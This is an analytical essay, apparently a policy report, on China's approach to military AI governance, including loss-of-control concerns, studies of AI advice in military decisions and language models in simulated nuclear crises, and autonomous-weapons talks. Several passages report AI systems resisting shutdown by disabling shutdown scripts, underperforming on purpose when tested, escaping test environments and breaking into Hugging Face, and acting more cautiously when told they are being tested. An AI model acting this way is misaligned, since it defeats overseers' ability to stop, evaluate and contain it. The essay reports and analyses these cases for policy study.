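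None of the framework's five chapters or three appendices is about military use, though some of the risks it describes would interest an army. These include groups of unmanned machines in which one faulty or infiltrated unit spreads its failure to the rest, and attackers who build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. But the framework is meant for developers, service providers and users, and the internet regulator has no authority over the PLA. At home, the Chinese authorities recommend that outsiders check companies' AI systems, but Dong did not propose even that much for armed forces.

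### Preparing for AI that escapes control

Chinese regulators were writing about losing control of AI well before September 2026. The Straits Times traces the idea to the first framework, of September 2024. That framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

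By 2026 the danger had become less hypothetical. In Framework 3.0 the committee cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when told to and disabled the script meant to shut them down. It also cites reports of models that deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee names no company, but the last example closely resembles the July incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the preface, the committee also describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what humans can predict and control.

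Under the agent guidelines of May 2026, which address part of this worry, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, stepping in, blocking it and recovering afterwards. If an agent started deleting a company's files, for example, the company should be able to notice, cut off the agent's access and restore the files. In February, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, had added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. Another of the newsletter's reports, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, describes plans for eight new standards on agents, six of them for the next year or two.

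It is harder to judge how high a priority this is. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in Chinese standards plans about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But a safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank, covered in an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the summer's break-ins, and some of the people behind it may have changed their minds.

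Chinese models have caused trouble of this kind too. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also notes that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will test open models. A company can presumably still refuse outside inspection of its most powerful unreleased model.

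### The week of 12 to 16 September

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on Saturday 12 September, and AI shares fell in the days that followed. The next day, a Chinese government magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical computer systems. He proposed a "comprehensive security barrier", as Hengesbaugh translates it in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Hengesbaugh, an American data lawyer, thinks China and the United States both have good reasons to govern AI more strictly. Framework 3.0 came out on Monday 14 September.

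According to Xinhua, when the foreign ministry responded to the American calls on Tuesday 15 September, Guo Jiakun also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and cited the new framework as proof that China was acting. He neither endorsed a slowdown nor attacked those who wanted one. Other responses from Beijing were harsher. Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic, and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

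Han Zheng raised AI rules at the forum's banquet that evening, and Dong spoke the next day.

Dong's speech came four days after Amodei's statement, but the timing doesn't show that it was China's military response. The calendar explains most of it. The Xiangshan forum also met in mid-September in 2024 and 2025, Cybersecurity Week is held every autumn, and the first two frameworks also came out in September. Framework 3.0 runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, so the committee can't have written it in the few days after Amodei's statement.

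Chinese officials had also been making similar points before Amodei spoke. China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about the combination of AI and biology, according to a brief that AI Safety in China published on 10 September. The Straits Times reported two days before Dong's speech that Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, had urged governments that month to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

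The content of the speech also suggests that Dong was not replying to an AI company. He listed AI with outer space and the deep sea, which would be odd in such a reply, and he is not reported to have said anything about the pace of research. Senior Chinese officials also rarely improvise, and their speeches normally go through several rounds of approval.

None of this rules out some influence from Amodei. An aide could have strengthened a sentence on the Monday or Tuesday, and only earlier drafts would show it. Officials may also have had in mind the talks with the United States later in September, in which AI was due to feature prominently. Asking for dialogue just before those talks made China look like the reasonable party, whether or not anyone planned it. The talks seem a more plausible influence on the text than Amodei, because the government had known about them for longer, but no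 published evidence settles the question.

Amodei's call probably does more to explain the attention Dong received. Journalists had been writing for four days about whether anyone could control AI when Dong mentioned the subject in front of them. In a quieter week, his few sentences on emerging domains near the end of a long speech might well have gone unreported abroad.

### Two later proposals for oversight

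Dong's call was less specific than a later UN proposal, as he offered neither a deadline nor an overseer. On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

China could easily support much of this. It wants the UN to lead, and Xi called for better global governance in his July speech, which Guterres attended. Independent oversight would be harder for China to support. If it meant that experts could question a government's account of its own AI systems, China would have to accept international checks of a kind it has so far recommended only for companies at home. If the new framework grew out of the UN's existing panel and dialogue, it would probably leave out military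 AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November, asks for less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to share alerts is still more concrete than Dong's request to share experience, because it specifies what kind of event the companies will report.

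Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call. China's absence fits its dislike of rules written by small groups. Hostility to the French hosts is a less likely reason, because at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a much broader declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris Call therefore does not commit the two governments with the most advanced AI to warn anyone when a system escapes control.

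## What dangers did Dong name, and how strong is the evidence for them?

Dong named two dangers, militarised misuse and risks spreading across boundaries, but gave no example of either. In the PLA Daily commentary, Xie Siqiang was more specific, pointing to biased data and to autonomous systems getting out of control as AI spreads quickly in command decisions and unmanned combat, but gave no cases or figures.

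Biased data could lead to a strategic misjudgement. Suppose a military trains a program to spot preparations for an attack, and most of its examples come from periods of tension with one rival. The program may learn to treat any unusual convoy as a sign of an attack, because its training data included few harmless ones. To a commander who already suspects the rival, the program's warning then looks like independent confirmation, even though the same slanted records may have shaped both the program and the commander's suspicion.

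"Out of control" (shikong) is a vaguer term. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes between a machine that stops working according to its rules or its users' wishes and people losing the ability to steer it. In the first case, a software fault might make a drone attack the wrong ship. In the second, the drone might work perfectly, but its crew could no longer call it back.

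Chinese officials and scholars had voiced this worry before the forum. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The same day, Yang (2026) reported in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* that Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, considered today's language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons. Jiang Tianjiao thought that an error on a real battlefield could make an international conflict worse.

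There is little public evidence on weapons escaping human control. Researchers know more about how AI advice affects people's military decisions and how language models behave when they are given the role of commander.

### Less time to check

A decision-support system shortens the time between a sensor detecting something and an officer receiving a proposal. If the officer spends the time saved on checking, the decision gets safer. But a commander who thinks the enemy has similar software may fear that the enemy will shoot first, and use the time to act sooner. A commander who does this drops the slow checks first, such as phoning another unit or waiting for a second drone to pass over.

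A larger number of proposed targets can have the same effect, even if no one decides to hurry. For example, an officer might have to approve every target during a twelve-hour shift. With 72 proposals, the officer has ten minutes for each. If better software produces 2,160 proposals, the officer has 20 seconds for each, although the approval rule has not changed.

The acceleration itself is well documented. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that an American army corps used AI support to cut its targeting time by a factor of 100. Twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not include the number of mistakes, which matters most for Dong's warning.

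CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from a Canadian think tank, argues that people have less chance to deliberate when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. This is plausible, but hard for anyone outside an army to measure. Even the best-known alleged case is disputed. Early press reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on each strike proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders who set the threshold are a greater concern than the operators who applied it.

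### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine's advice, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting that advice even when it is good.

Both can kill people. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system misclassified it as a missile, killing both crew members. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

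Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both habits in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

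In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9%. Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

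Both groups seem to have made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds, though this figure is probably too high. According to the paper, it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should have been roughly 520 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

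The cadets also changed their answer more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told testing was still under way (4.6%). The civilians hardly reacted to this difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' reaction as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it often would be, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A real system that had passed its tests on biased data would also be described as extensively tested.

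*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports that researchers rebuilt a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). They found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike might do heavy collateral damage. The researchers knew that most people expected too much trust, and may have expected it themselves. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion weakened and people assessed the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging as long as the explanations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

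Other work on soldiers also finds caution. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges about AI in strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues list this among the studies in which military personnel trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how it should be used. A survey shows only what officers think they would do. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment that put people in realistic simulations and recorded their actual choices about using lethal force. The experiment suggested that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

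Experiments have given little support to the idea that soldiers simply obey a computer. But participants are not under fire, and they know that someone is studying them. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for a habit to form. An older review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get things right for six months may therefore be more likely to miss its next error than a cadet using it for the first time.

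### Why most warnings of a rare attack are false

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 events a year, such as rocket launches and odd radar echoes, and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes about ten false alarms a year, or a thousand in a century. If a real attack comes once a century and the system always catches it, officers will receive about 1,001 alarms in that time, of which one will be real.

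The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99.9% of events correctly, even though about 99.9% of its alarms would be false. An officer who knew only the advertised figure would trust an alarm far too much, and one who had seen ten false alarms a year might ignore a real one.

Better technology helps, but less than one might expect. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there is still one false alarm a year, and about one alarm in a hundred is real. The same proportion is real with the original system if a crisis raises the chance of attack in the coming year to one in ten. The officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but it is still almost certainly false.

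A second sensor helps much more. If it also misreads 0.1% of harmless events, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the two will raise a false alarm together only about once a century. Roughly half of their joint alarms would then be real. But two programs trained on the same biased data may well misread the same event, in which case the second would increase confidence in the warning without making it much more accurate.

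A check like this mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. He had only minutes to decide, and a faster command system might have left him even less time to wait for the radar.

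### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have let language models make the decisions without human involvement. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders in simulated conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Those models are now long out of date, and newer experiments are more elaborate.

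In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

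In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, with three cases. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Two of those three cases were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to imitate a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the escalation looked deliberate to the opponent. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action short of all-out war, and an accident then turned it into all-out war. In other games, a model that had escalated by accident planned to use its apparent recklessness to its advantage.

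Time pressure also seemed to change behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a military that had tested this model only in slow-moving crises would have badly underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons in the scenarios with deadlines.

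The set-up probably encouraged escalation. The games had winners and losers, Payne's briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The models also played against each other, with no adviser or ally to object.

A much larger experiment produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of a Washington think tank and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

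Payne's result differs partly because Payne counted games instead of answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. The rest of the difference may come from the games themselves, in which each side reacted to the other and had something to win.

More worryingly, Jensen and colleagues found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. They put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might have been quite different. Consistency does not guarantee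 restraint, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical crises, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect the kind of data bias Xie had in mind, or it may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Jensen and colleagues do not try to decide between the two.

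The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model chooses to use nuclear weapons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the chance to launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario with evenly matched sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Four other models launched almost every time in every language. Touchent had framed the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, and the prompt did not mention civilians. The launch rates are therefore poor evidence of what the models would advise in a real conflict. But the gap between languages suggests that a system tested in one language may behave differently in another. Payne worked in English, as did Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent added Japanese,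 French and Portuguese, so the results may not hold for a PLA officer who writes in Chinese.

A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models afterwards. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, but a defence ministry that told a model it was being tested could still overestimate how well the model would behave in use.

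Most of these experiments lack a human comparison, so it is hard to say whether the models are more warlike than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes one, and both the human participants and all the models chose harsher actions in the second round of a simulated crisis than in the first. But in an earlier wargame, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

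Simulations like these can show a military that a model gives unstable advice or becomes more aggressive under a deadline. They can't show how often AI advice would lead to war, because real leaders have other advisers, know that they could die, and can ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format offered no option to request more information or to message the other side privately. Armed forces would also presumably use specially configured systems, which could behave better or worse than the general-purpose models tested.

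### Would people still be in command?

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that the danger is great, because no government has proposed letting a chatbot launch missiles. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The trust experiments suggest that military personnel do not simply follow software recommendations. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. The 290 people killed by the Vincennes might have lived if its crew had believed the machine, and a program does not panic or get tired.

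This is a good argument against predictions that AI will start a nuclear war by itself, but it is weaker for other military uses of AI. The nuclear promises do not cover the choice of conventional targets or the analysis that reaches a leader before a nuclear decision. If software has filtered out reassuring reports, a president can decide freely but with a false picture of the enemy.

AI could also increase the number of mistaken strikes even if it reduced the error rate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI decision-support systems increase the scale and speed at which a military can find and attack targets. Suppose a staff plans 100 strikes a week and gets 5% wrong, which is five mistakes. If AI let it plan 1,000 a week and get only 2% wrong, it would make 20 mistakes.

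A person's presence also doesn't determine how much judgement they exercise. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points to the way people hand parts of their judgement to the system as their work changes, and rejects the idea that the main risks lie in the technology itself. Kahn and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about training, add that an army could instruct staff, through its standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The errors would then come from those procedures, even if every operator had excellent judgement.

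### When an accident looks like an attack

Dong's other worry, about risks crossing boundaries, had a partial real-life test two months before the speech. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and it had informed the police. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). It also promised to support a joint investigation, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

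For five days, the public knew that an AI system had attacked a company but not whose system it was. Hugging Face accused no government, and the case caused no diplomatic incident. It helped that both companies operate in the United States and had good reasons to cooperate.

The same kind of accident could be much more dangerous with a different victim. An American company's agents might escape from a test and get into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese investigators would find a fast, persistent intrusion through servers in several countries, with no demand for money, which could look much like the work of a foreign intelligence service. The company might not yet have noticed that its agents were loose. If it admitted the escape, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe a company from a rival country. If China's navy also used the port and there was a crisis over Taiwan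 that week, some commanders might want to respond before the investigators had finished.

The nationalities could just as easily be reversed, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 has also got around a test environment. Even if a government traced an attack to a Chinese model, it would not necessarily know who was running it or in which country, because anyone, including an attacker, can download some Chinese models. Hugging Face used one of these, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after the safety restrictions on commercial models blocked its requests.

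A group that wanted two governments to blame each other could also use an AI system that works fast and is hard to trace. Tsinghua CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, warns more broadly that terrorists and international criminal gangs could use advanced models to endanger international security.

No government is publicly known to have mistaken an AI accident for an attack by another state. In the July incident, agents escaped, broke into an outside organisation and left the victim unsure who was responsible, which showed that the early steps towards such a mistake can happen. The later steps are speculation. Governments have generally been slow to blame one another for cyberattacks and have rarely answered them with force, which gives investigators time to find out what happened. Investigators would have the least time if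 an intrusion disabled military communications or warning systems during a crisis, when commanders might expect an attack to begin that way.

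## Which rules on military AI has China supported, and which has it refused?

Chinese diplomats set out their positions on military AI in writing long before Dong's speech. Since 2016 they have supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, with some wavering, but the ban they propose covers only weapons so unusual that armies would probably not want them. China has also signed or voted for several general statements on military AI, but it has usually abstained on more specific texts or declined to sign them.

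### The five features

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have restricted landmines and banned blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include China, the United States and Russia. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). According to the American law and security website Lawfare, China wanted a protocol similar to the one on blinding lasers.

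China's next paper, in April 2018, defined the weapons it had in mind. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online article, lists the five features that China considered essential:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries a large enough charge to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **No way to stop it.** Once someone has activated the weapon, nobody can end its mission.
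- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims whatever the situation and whoever the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns by itself from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five features to count, so each one makes the category smaller.

The paper did not repeat China's support for a treaty, according to Lawfare. But on 13 April, a few days after its release, the Chinese delegation told a CCW meeting that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, according to *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an analysis by the American think tank CNAS. Governments could still develop and stockpile the weapons. CNAS points out that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for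 fully autonomous drone swarms. The proposed ban would have allowed this contest.

### The papers of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper on military AI in general to a CCW review conference. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reports that it was China's first on the subject. China asked governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent with military AI and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. It also wanted people to be able to suspend the relevant weapons at any time, and called for risk management, common rules and help for developing countries. Dong's requests for risk assessment and rule-making therefore repeat ones China made almost five years earlier.

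*Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that China started this discussion to look like a responsible international player. That is probably true, but governments often sincerely support proposals that also improve their image.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. Unacceptable systems have the five features from 2018, and China suggested a treaty to prohibit them. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous but always stay under human control, and a person can suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. China wanted countries to regulate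 acceptable systems according to risk, with each country choosing its own measures.

Many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable by China's criteria. One example is an anti-ship missile that flies to an area and searches for a warship with its own radar. It isn't unacceptable, because it looks for a particular kind of target and doesn't learn during flight, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. Navies have owned missiles like this for decades, and China did not explain in the paper what should happen to them.

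### Testing a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an officer sends one over a stretch of front to destroy air-defence radars. Its software recognises a radar by its signal, and the drone attacks without human approval. The officer can press a button to call it back until the last few seconds, but the button would not work if the enemy jammed the radio link.

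| Feature in China's definition | While the recall button works | After the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the officer can intervene | Probably |
| No way to stop it | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it attacks only radars | No |
| Evolution | No, its software stays the same | No |

The recall button is enough to keep the munition out of the ban, even though the weapon picks its own target, which the officer may never see. If jamming blocks the recall, nobody can stop the munition from killing, but it still falls outside the ban because it attacks only radars and does not learn on its own. To bring it under the ban, engineers would have to make it attack whatever it found and also let it acquire abilities they had not foreseen, which would make it about as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

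The entry for autonomy after jamming is only "probably" because China did not specify when a task begins. If it begins at launch, no human is involved once the link is gone. If it begins when the officer chooses the area and type of target, a human has been involved, as would be true of almost any weapon that a person sends out.

Under the 2022 paper, the munition could count as acceptable while its link works, provided it can reliably tell a military radar from a civilian one, such as one at an airport. It would stop being acceptable when the enemy jammed the link. Requiring such weapons to disarm themselves or fly home when they lose contact could solve this problem, but China did not propose that.

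### China's reasons and the critics' reply

China argued in the working paper that the parties must agree on a definition before they can negotiate any practical controls. It said that much of the technology also has civilian uses, so the parties would disagree more as the discussion broadened. It also said that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and even affect peaceful uses. China added that autonomy is often harmless, since a reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly itself for hours without taking part in killing anyone.

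The blinding-laser protocol is a narrow ban that worked. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. Governments would probably have rejected a ban on all military lasers.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in China's proposal. When states agreed the laser protocol in 1995, a Chinese state arms company was marketing a blinding laser, the ZM-87, and production later stopped. That ban restricted a weapon China was trying to sell, but no comparable Chinese product is known to meet all five conditions in the definition of autonomous weapons.

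Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the critics' case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), arguing that by requiring all five features at once, China leaves out a wide range of new weapons, many of which it is developing itself. Using some of these weapons could still break the laws of war, for instance if they failed to tell civilians from fighters in a crowded street. It would also be harder to decide who was responsible if an officer was nominally supervising the weapon at the time. Mako finds no change in China's threshold in the CCW talks through 2025.

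The ban would also add little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, with or without software. Being indiscriminate is one of China's five conditions, and a weapon must meet all five to be banned, so the treaty would cover only some of the weapons that are already illegal.

China did leave some room for change. It wrote in the working paper that the features of an unacceptable system should include the five but not be limited to them, and it encouraged more precise criteria for autonomy and evolution. This could mean that negotiators might later add other kinds of banned weapon, or that a weapon would have to meet a sixth condition to be banned.

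The critics seem right about the ban, but their reply applies less well to China's position as a whole. The requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time would rule out the jammed munition and many missiles if every government took it seriously. But each government would judge its own weapons, and Mako notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons for legality.

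### Shen Jian's statement

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, addressed military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026, three months before Dong's speech. Fudan University's summary of his statement, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), reports that he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend. China therefore wants to manage military AI and is not proposing a general ban.

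Shen said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. The word "relevant" does not specify which weapons Shen meant. As in the 2022 paper, "human control" could mean that an officer supervises a weapon and can stop it but does not have to approve each attack.

He also called on the UN to play an "appropriate role" in governing military AI. Chinese officials use much stronger language when they discuss civilian AI, calling the UN the "main channel". The difference may come from the translation or the summary, but it would make sense for a major military power to want the UN less involved in weapons than in, say, AI training for poorer countries.

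Finally, Shen wanted every country to take part in a framework based on consensus. This would give developing countries a voice and let China block any decision it opposed. Dong's reference to "all parties" consulting one another fits this preference, though he did not mention consensus.

The government also set out its wider ambitions in a 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which includes a chapter titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". Dong later spoke of AI under the same heading.

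### The CCW talks

In 2023 the CCW parties gave a group of government experts three years to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of comments.

The May 2025 version of the chair's draft defined an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The loitering munition fits this definition whether or not the recall button works. The draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require suitable human judgement and control over the rest, so it would not automatically ban the munition. China's approach has the same two levels, but the chair's draft defines autonomous weapons much more broadly.

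Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. Delegates still disagreed about the content. *CCW Report*, by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes complaints in early 2026 that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared.

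The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair later told the CCW parties, according to a UN transcript. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described the result as an agreement among 128 countries on a text defining these weapons. China had therefore let a draft of some rules go forward twelve days before Dong called for rules. This is modest evidence of support, because joining a consensus means only that a government did not object.

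The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

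The talks failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session in which delegates could not overcome Russia's objections, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an agreement by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding until they had drafted it.

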